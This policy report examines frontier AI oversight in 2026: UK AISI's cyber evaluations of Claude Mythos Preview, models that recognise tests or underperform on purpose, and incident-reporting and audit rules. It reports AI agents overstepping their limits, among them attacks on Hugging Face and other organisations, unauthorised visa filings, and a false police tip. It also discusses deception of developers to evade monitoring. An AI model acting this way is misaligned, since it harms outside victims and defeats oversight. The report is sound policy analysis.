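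Under the bill, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so an agency couldn't block a model by doing nothing. But if the NSA had too few testers, dangerous models could be deployed unexamined, so the bill would protect the public only if Congress also paid for enough staff.

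### UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Britain has published much more about its results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers an Anthropic model announced on 7 April 2026. In one set of tests, called capture-the-flag challenges, the model had to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

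Each challenge tests a narrow skill, but a real attacker usually has to combine dozens of steps across several machines. UK AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it process up to 100 million tokens in each attempt.

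Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Most of that lead came from the three completed attempts, which account for 96 of Mythos's roughly 220 steps. Its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus's average.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

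Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes are consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 60%, and six with about 31% to 83%. The improvement on The Last Ones could therefore be due to chance, although the success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

Even a 30% success rate could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since five independent attempts would give about an 83% chance of at least one success. But failed attempts have no consequences in the simulation, while in a defended network the first failure might set off an alarm and give the defenders time to shut the attacker out.

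UK AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and lack security tools that real networks often have. Mythos Preview isn't penalised for setting off alerts, and it starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. UK AISI concludes that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it is inside, but can't say whether it could attack a well-defended one. The finding is still worrying because many small organisations have weak defences. UK AISI advises them to install security updates regularly, control who has access to their systems and keep comprehensive logs.

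The April results also show why a failure can be hard to interpret. Cooling Tower tests attacks on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed the test, but it got stuck in the sections with ordinary IT systems, so the result provided little evidence of how well the model could attack industrial equipment.

According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, but Anthropic gave a much stronger version to participants in Project Glasswing, its early-access programme. UK AISI's results are consistent with this: GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview it tested both finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's first report, which described testing before deployment, therefore apparently covered a weaker model than the one Glasswing participants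 received.

### Too little time and too little effort

A month can be a short time to test a model, because testers have to connect it to their systems, run the tests, read through what it did and write up their findings. If they report a serious flaw on day 22 and the developer fixes it by day 28, the testers have two days left to check the fix. They are likely to drop slow studies first, such as a trial of whether novices do better laboratory work with the model's help.

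Giving testers earlier access would help more than delaying release, which costs the developer money. Testers could prepare on unfinished versions of the model and use the last weeks before release to check what had changed. They could also keep testing after release. Evaluators stationed inside companies would have still more time.

Testers also have to get the model to do its best, which researchers call elicitation. They need to write good instructions, give the model suitable tools and enough time, and use a good scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools and organises its work. If they do any of this badly, a dangerous model can look harmless.

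UK AISI deliberately limits the model's effort in one set of tests, which tracks progress over time by estimating the length of the longest cyber tasks a model can complete 80% of the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert would need. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

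For these estimates, UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, one-fortieth of the limit on its simulated networks, and uses a simple scaffold. It says this setup understates what the models can do. The limit makes models easier to compare, and without it their success rates would be too high for UK AISI to calculate the estimates.

That method works for measuring a trend, but an official deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know the most it can do. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens. Attackers may also have months after release to find better methods. A failed test therefore shows only that these testers could not get the model to succeed with this budget.

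### Models that recognise a test

A model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use. Invented company names or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave may reveal the test. The model may then behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly on a dangerous task.

The first problem mainly affects tests of how a model tends to behave. A model that completes a 32-step attack has the ability to do so, even if it knew the network was fake. But if a model passes up a staged opportunity to steal a password, it may do so only because it recognised the test.

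Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by running the same task in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one. If its behaviour differs, the artificial version is probably misleading. To check whether the model is failing on purpose, they can train it a little more on similar tasks. A sudden large improvement would suggest that it was. They can also read its written reasoning for any mention of a test. None of these checks is conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it and may behave the same way in both versions.

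### Signs of an uninformative test

Many of these faults leave signs in the results or in the account of how the testers got them.

| Sign | Possible problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Several models score near 100% or near zero | The test can't tell them apart | Add harder tasks, or give credit for partial progress |
| The score was still rising when the tokens ran out | The budget limited the score | Allow more tokens and report the score at several budgets |
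| The model refused many tasks | The test measured its safeguards instead of its ability | Test again without safeguards and report both results |
| Most attempts stopped at the same early step | One obstacle hid the model's other abilities | Start some attempts after that step |
| The model behaved differently in a more realistic version | It may have recognised the test | Base the scenarios on real use |
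| The testers saw no dangerous behaviour in a few attempts | They may have missed something rare | Make more attempts and state how rare a behaviour they could have detected |
| The report gives only the final outcomes | The model may have done harm along the way | Read the full record of its actions |
| The developer changed the model after the test | The results may not apply to the released version | Test that version too |

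Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in UK AISI's trend measurements every time, even with a token limit. UK AISI is now developing harder simulations with active defences.

Testers may need many attempts to detect rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 5% of attempts, testers who make ten attempts will miss it about 60% of the time. They would need 59 attempts to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

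Reading the full record is especially important for agents, which take many actions on their own. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, gave the example of an agent that might book the right flight but make a serious mistake while doing so. A test that checks only the booking would miss the mistake. Kapoor said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

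### Too few testers

Nearly all these remedies take staff time, and CAISI has little to spare. Its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of UK AISI's, the Associated Press reported, and it has also lost staff. At a hypothetical $250,000 a year per qualified tester, including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 testers and leave nothing for computing.

An understaffed team may reuse old tests or read only summaries of the results. It may also ask the developer's engineers to set up the tests, which gives the company more influence over the outcome. It would help to borrow specialists from other agencies, as CAISI already does through its taskforce. The team could also test fewer models more thoroughly, using developers' scheduled reports to pick those whose abilities had grown the most since the last review.

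## Getting word of incidents

Testing can cause incidents, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga says that, by his count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts between July and October of unauthorised actions during training or testing. He thinks the full number is probably above 80. About half of the incidents reached somebody outside the company.

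### Five incidents and how long notice took

Three dates matter in each case: when the event happened, when the developer discovered it and when the developer told someone. Hoefer treats the intervals between them separately. The time to discovery depends mostly on how well a company monitors its agents, and the time from discovery to notice depends on how quickly it decides to report the event.

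| Incident in 2026 | Event | Developer discovered it | Notice | Event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models break into three organisations during evaluations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, in a public disclosure | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Anthropic test model files US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October, to the State Department | At least 130 days for the first |
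| OpenAI agent opens non-public Medicare files in Australia | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the Australian government | 84 days |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July | The victim knew first |
| Anthropic test model sends a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October, to the police | 81 days |

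The visa dates come from *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), and the Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure.

As with the Philadelphia tip, most of the delay in the Medicare case came before discovery. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn about the Medicare files, depending on when in August it did so, and then another 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government.

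Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed within days because it is a technology company and the attack on it was conspicuous. Police tip lines and visa forms routinely receive false and incomplete submissions, so the people handling them had no reason to suspect an AI model.

### What counts as an incident

A company needs a clear definition of an incident to report incidents consistently. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary practices of 16 October, gives the most precise American definition so far. A "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that keep it under human oversight. An event can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the company. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer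 system is the target, a control incident is caused by the AI system itself.

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the agencies don't treat the result as a control incident. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the document's examples from outside cybersecurity, which include contacting outsiders without permission, making unauthorised payments and moving physical equipment.

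The TechRadar article calls the exclusion of hidden instructions a blind spot. Distinguishing between an attacker hijacking an agent and an agent exceeding its task is useful for studying the causes of failures, because the two call for different fixes. But a company whose files an agent has copied needs to know at once, whether or not an attacker was involved, and the developer may take weeks to work that out. A reporting rule should therefore let the developer report an incident before classifying it.

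Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, classify events by how far they have gone. A hazard is a flaw in the system, and a situation arises when that flaw meets the outside world. A near miss could have caused harm but didn't, while a harm event caused it. Anthropic's breaches are an example. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. The connection was a hazard, and starting a hacking test on those machines created a situation. A failed attack on a real company would have been a near miss, and the successful attacks were harm events. Reporting the open connection could have prevented the later stages.

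### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim studied nine American industries with established incident reporting, from nuclear power to rail, and identified seven choices that anyone designing such a system has to make. The table shows these choices for two very different systems. The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports from pilots and other aviation workers, while California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to the state.

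| Choice | Options | Aviation Safety Reporting System | SB 53 incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims or others, to a regulator or another body | Aviation workers to NASA, which does not regulate airlines | Developers and the public to the Office of Emergency Services |
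| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and some security |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Any of them, but mostly short of harm | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes names | Confidential |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Warnings about hazards | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |

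The choices depend on one another. A voluntary system won't get many reports if it passes them to an agency that fines people, and removing names from reports makes it hard to hold anyone responsible.

AI developers control the logs, but their customers also see models fail, so it matters who may report incidents. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot for sharing reports. He said that governments and businesses using the models also encounter serious failures and near misses, which may not trigger any existing duty to report. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reported that participating countries would first agree on common categories of incident, then on how to exchange information securely.

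### Why learning and punishment conflict

Most of what a safety official could learn comes from incidents that hurt nobody. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, 18% minor or temporary harm, and 82% none. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a law that required companies to report only major harm would produce fewer than ten reports per thousand incidents. The other 990 or more would show which safeguards nearly fail and how often, but the government would hear of them only if companies chose to report them.

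Legal exposure makes companies less likely to report incidents. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court proceedings. Fear of lawsuits also leads some firms to deliberately keep fewer records of what went wrong. A punitive system can therefore leave a company without the evidence it needs to fix the problem.

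Aviation separates collecting incident reports from enforcement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can punish airlines and pilots, so it had NASA, which can't, collect the voluntary reports. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA may not use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

American railways copied the design, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Legal protection is evidently not enough to make companies join if they see little benefit. AI developers look more like the railways than like aviation. They compete intensely, and Wei and Heim add that labour unions, which help to run another of aviation's voluntary programmes, hardly exist in the AI industry.

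There is also evidence that punishment has a deterrent effect, which a purely voluntary system would give up. When American states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, consumer complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, perhaps because firms became more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief also took the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

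Wei and Heim conclude that a government that wants both learning and accountability may need separate systems. That seems right for AI. One system would require reports of serious harm and carry penalties, and the other would be a protected channel for near misses, run by an agency with no power to punish. In the United States, NIST could run the protected channel, since it writes standards and doesn't regulate anyone. The October practices already invite companies to share near misses with NIST, but also with the NSA and CISA, and they offer no legal protection comparable to aviation's.

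### What the laws require

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, in force | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
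| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, a US House bill | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | Secretary of Commerce | $2 million per violation, for each day it continues |

California's deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which SB 53 limits to four kinds:

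- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

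For every type of incident except the last, the developer has to report only if someone has been harmed. New York's list is similar to California's, and the main difference is how quickly developers must report.

The European rules are broader. A serious incident includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act sets no deadline in days for providers of models with systemic risk, but the voluntary code of practice does. A provider has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. Each period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and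 a final report within 60 days after that. These stages let officials act before the company finishes its investigation. Article 73 of the Act sets similar deadlines for AI in high-risk uses such as hiring, but EU legislators have postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a broader proposal, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives in June. The Commerce Secretary would have 180 days after it became law to decide which models it covers. Developers would have to report a model that tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission. They would also have to report thefts of model weights and some credible attempts to steal them.

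Developers would also have to report cases in which serious harm was likely but was avoided for reasons other than their own safeguards. This is a sensible addition, but it leaves out near misses in which a safeguard did prevent the harm, which standard-writers would also want to know about.

When a report describes an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would have 48 hours to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, and 30 days to pass on supplemental reports. The June draft sets no deadline for passing on an ordinary first report, which looks like a drafting error.

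The bill would require developers to report incidents but limit how those reports could be used against them. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer that sent it, and governments could not use the information to regulate or prosecute that developer. Officials could still use the information to prevent a danger to national security or public safety, and anyone could sue using information obtained independently of the report.

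That last exception may do little for a victim who never noticed the intrusion. The bill requires the developer to tell the Commerce Department but not the victim, and it exempts the report from freedom-of-information laws. If the bill had applied to the false tip, Anthropic could have complied without calling Philadelphia. The voluntary federal practices include coordinating with affected parties, and Congress could require developers to do so without changing the rest of the bill.

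### Which incidents would have counted

None of the five incidents in the table clearly meets California's definition. They caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. Only the clause about deception might apply. The model in the Philadelphia case deceived the police, but SB 53 covers only deception of the developer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their limits during a test of hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not have applied. But for the clause to apply, OpenAI would have had to conclude that the agents had deceived it and that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California officials decided that the attack fell below the threshold.

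Most of the five would count as control incidents under the federal practices. Hoefer thinks the visa applications fit the description, and the false tip was an unauthorised message to an outsider. Anthropic's breaches are harder to classify because it is debatable whether the models attacked their targets without instruction. They were taking a hacking test and had been told that their surroundings were simulated.

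Moran's bill has a similar gap. It excludes behaviour that arises solely from an evaluation designed to provoke it, as long as the model is not in public use and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act if it were. The exclusion makes sense for harmless laboratory results, which would otherwise swamp the Commerce Department. But Anthropic could have argued that it covered hacking during a hacking test, even though the models broke into three real organisations. The exclusion should not apply once a model affects anyone outside the test.

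Some proposals would miss nearly all of these cases because they cover models only after deployment, and in 2026 the models did most of their known damage during training and testing. One such proposal, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), compares frontier AI with civil nuclear power and aviation and argues for a mandatory national-security incident system for deployed models.

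Broader definitions of an incident bring in more reports of little value, and vague ones let companies interpret them in their own favour. When the US road safety agency was unclear about which documents on vehicle defects it wanted, some carmakers denied that a problem concerned safety, and one of them later recalled vehicles for the problem the agency had identified. A list of concrete events, such as an AI agent entering a computer system without its operator's authorisation, would be harder to dispute than a criterion like "materially increased catastrophic risk".

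### A clock that starts at discovery

California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the company discovers it, so a company that checks its systems less often can legally report much later. Suppose two companies each have a reportable incident on 1 March. One monitors its agents continuously, discovers the incident on 2 March and investigates for 17 days before reporting on 19 March, which is too late. The other reads its logs once a quarter, discovers its incident on 31 May and reports on 14 June, within the deadline. Only the first company faces a penalty, although officials heard from it 18 days after the incident and from the second company after 105 days.

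Anthropic told the police about the false tip nine days after discovering it. If SB 53's definition had covered the tip and Anthropic had told California at the same time, it would have been well within the law's 15-day limit. OpenAI would have met a 15-day limit in the Medicare case if it had discovered the access on or after 26 August. Both companies would have missed the seven-day limit in Moran's bill and the 72-hour limit in New York's law, but those limits also start only after discovery.

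Counting the reporting deadline from the date of the incident would create a worse problem, because a company that found a six-month-old incident would already have missed the deadline and might prefer to say nothing. Companies would also have a reason not to search old logs. The visa applications became known only because Anthropic found incidents from months earlier and reported them.

Moran's bill goes a little further than California by starting the reporting deadline when a developer "reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened. A company then can't delay by claiming that its investigation isn't finished, but if it never reads its logs, it won't form that belief and the deadline won't start. American health-privacy rules handle this better by treating a data breach as discovered on the first day that an organisation knew about it, or would have known with reasonable diligence.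 Applied to AI, that rule would let a regulator ask how often a competent developer reviews what its agents do, and count the deadline from the day such a review would have found the incident.

Reports should also give both the date an incident happened and the date the company discovered it. Reports under SB 53 include only the first, while those under Moran's bill would include the second, with no separate entry for the first. Officials need both dates to see which companies are slow to notice incidents. They could then publish the industry's typical delay without naming any company.

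Even a well-designed reporting deadline may be too slow for incidents involving AI agents if it is measured in days. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures could unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. An incident report can help later victims, but it will rarely stop an attack that is over in an hour. The October practices therefore ask developers to build ways to block or stop an agent quickly, and to set up channels through which outsiders can alert them.

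### "Not optional"

On 9 October, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force issued a statement to all AI companies. They said it was "not optional" for developers to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm and work with the owners of affected systems to prevent a repeat.

The statement, which Curi and colleagues published in full, specified no penalty. It referred to a "memorandum of understanding" with the developers, apparently the voluntary White House Accord, and didn't define "incident" or "immediately". A company that reported every unexpected action by every test agent would overwhelm the task force with trivial reports, so each company has to decide for itself which ones to report.

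The administration itself seemed unsure how binding the duty to report was. On 15 October the task force assigned Emil Michael to design the reporting system. The federal practices, published a day later, are voluntary. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that on 17 October Jay Clayton used the visa case to explain why the task force was considering mandatory reporting. His explanation suggests that reporting was not already mandatory.

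Michael's system has made some progress since then, but little of it is public. At the task force's meeting on 12 November, he described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing information about cybersecurity. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* gave no details of the standards. On 3 December, officials and the Accord's signatories set several dates, but none that CNA reported was for the incident-reporting system.

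Participants at the November meeting also discussed how banks, energy companies and other critical services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. These organisations are potential victims, so officials could use their reports to check what developers say. But a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December, just as the task force was trying to encourage more sharing.

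Companies may still comply with the October demand, because the government has other ways to hurt them. In June it used its export powers to force two Anthropic models off the market. A developer might reasonably fear similar treatment if it concealed an incident, but it might equally fear that a frank report would provoke the same response. That second fear is stronger because the FTC's chairman is one of the task force's leaders and the October statement told companies to cooperate fully with law enforcement. This arrangement may suit a system meant to hold companies accountable, but it is close to the opposite of what worked in aviation. If Michael wants companies to report near misses as well as disasters, he will probably need to have the reports sent to an office that has promised not to pass them to the FTC, and Congress would have to make that promise binding.

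### Warning before harm

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a way to warn the government when someone first finds that a model can do something dangerous, before any incident occurs. They borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately so that it can release a fix before criminals learn of the flaw.

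Under the plan, anyone who finds such a capability, whether a developer, an outside tester or a government laboratory, reports it to a coordinating office. The office judges how serious the evidence is and passes important reports to the people who can prepare a defence. These might be CISA and the makers of the vulnerable software for a cyber capability, or health officials and companies that sell synthetic DNA for a biological one. Some reports would be mandatory and others voluntary.

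Early warning gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before a model is released. Suppose a developer finds in testing, 90 days before release, that a model can break into a common type of hospital system. Hospitals that need 60 days to install a fix would finish a month before release if told at once, but would be exposed for two months if told only on release day. An incident report after release would reach them only once an attacker had already found the weakness.

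Part of the idea is already in Moran's bill, which makes certain capabilities reportable even if no one has misused them. They include abilities that could materially help attacks on important software or the development of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A seven-day deadline is hard to apply to a capability, which doesn't have a clear date as a break-in does. Evidence of an ability builds up over many tests, so the company may not know when it first had reason to believe the model had it. Current frontier models are also good enough at hacking that nearly every new one might qualify. If every model triggered a report, a coordinator would have little help in deciding which one needs attention, so the Commerce Department would have to specify which test results count as a significant advance.

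The bill's clause on automated AI research is too narrow. It covers only a model that has shown "when unprompted" that it can speed up the development of advanced AI. Developers normally tell their models to do such work, so a company could automate much of its research without having to report anything under this clause.

Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It is unclear how they use the agreement. Such an agreement can help a rival laboratory strengthen its safeguards, but the hospital in the example would not be warned unless one of the companies also told the government or the software maker.

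Early warnings also create a security risk. A report that a model can defeat a particular hospital system is useful to anyone who wants to attack such a system, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. The coordinator proposed by O'Brien and colleagues would reduce that risk by sending each report only to the defenders who need it.

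## Checking that reports are true and complete

An early warning is useful only if it is accurate. Suppose a developer tells officials that its new model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks. The report could mislead them in three ways:

- False statement: the model completed 31 tasks, and the company wrote 12.
- Selective report: the company ran the test twice, first with basic software tools and then with good ones. The model completed 12 tasks and then 31, and the company reported only the first result.
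- Mismeasurement: the company used only the basic tools and honestly reported 12. A better tester would have got 31.

Officials read the same sentence whether a report is false, selective or based on a mismeasurement, but they need different evidence to find the problem. They can identify a false statement by checking it against the test log. A selective report matches that log, so officials have to learn that a second test took place. With mismeasurement, there is no evidence to find until somebody runs a better test.

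| Check | False statement | Selective report | Mismeasurement | Access needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Deter it, if officials can prove it | Only if the company had to give a complete answer | No | Power to obtain records | The company answers slowly or thinly |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Only if staff know the test was weak | A safe channel to officials | Staff fear dismissal, or few of them know enough |
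| Outside audit | Yes | Yes, if auditors choose what to examine | Partly | Records, systems and staff | The company narrows the scope or picks a friendly auditor |
| Evaluators inside the company | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they can run their own tests | Much the same access as employees | They grow close to the staff, or see only selected projects |
| Independent tests | Show that something is wrong | Show that something is wrong | Yes | The model, with and without safeguards | Testers get too little time or a weaker version |

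### Penalties

Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a US federal agency can go to prison for up to five years, even if the report was voluntary. This applies to what a developer's staff tell CAISI, although the developer can decline to answer CAISI's questions.

Selective answers are harder to punish than false ones. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a businessman under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one, but did not mention that he had had one himself. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true, and said the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question.

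Officials can apply that lesson when they write a form. They can ask a company for every test of hacking ability it ran between two dates, with all the results, rather than ask whether it found any dangerous abilities. They can also have a senior executive certify that the list is complete, so that leaving out a test would make the certificate false. Chief executives of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports in a similar way since 2002.

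The EU's AI Act goes further than most American law because its fines cover incomplete answers as well as incorrect ones. California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption is fair to engineers who make honest mistakes, but it means the penalties don't address measurement errors made in good faith.

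In a test of an older law, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it tested its models in secure environments with constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

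The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Mitiga's co-founder had counted only about 30 public accounts of incidents from four developers combined. The two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident, but the gap suggests that public disclosures left out many of them.

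No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had found, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The state is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition and wants $2,500 per violation, according to Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $200,000, which is very little for OpenAI. The total might be far higher if the court instead counted each misleading communication separately. The state is also asking for an injunction, and an order to change how OpenAI monitors its tests would probably matter more than the money.

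### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a developer ran a second test. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

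The protection covers only employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a contractor who runs tests may not qualify. The employee must also have good reason to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or created a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. Other California law protects employees who report illegal conduct more generally. But employees still cannot be sure of protection if they report an alarming event that no law required the company to report. California officials put the Hugging Face attack in that category.

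SB 53 also does not clearly protect employees who talk to outside evaluators. According to the AI newsletter thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now tell evaluators less.

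The EU has a more direct route, an encrypted channel for anonymous reports that the AI Office opened in November 2025. The EU's general whistleblower protections have also covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A company can still limit what any one employee knows by dividing work among separate teams, so officials need to be able to combine partial accounts and ask anonymous sources follow-up questions.

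### What an auditor needs to see

Auditors compare a company's claims with its records, and they are more likely to find omissions if they choose which records to read. Suppose a company's agents completed 10,000 test runs. Incidents occurred in 80 of them, but the company reported only 30. An auditor who reads 100 runs chosen at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 50 missing incidents. Reading about 600 would raise the chance to 95%. If the company chooses the runs, the auditor could read thousands without finding any of the missing incidents.

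Starting with the runs that the company's monitoring software flagged would be quicker, but it would miss any problems the software didn't detect. A good audit would examine both flagged and unflagged runs.

Auditors need people to explain the records they receive. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people. He argues that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. He also thinks an audit team needs someone with the expertise for every role on the development team, or it can't check that part of the work. Government agencies and most private auditors would find that standard hard to meet.

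### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the main federal attempt so far to get outside auditors into frontier AI companies. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, President Trump signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI.

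The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company agreed to:

1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways
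2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work as intended
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the process, receive reports from the internal teams and outside auditors, and see that the company fixes what they find.

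The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and acknowledged that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later.

When officials met the companies on 3 December, they agreed on dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement. (The statement listed SpaceX instead of xAI.)

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls |
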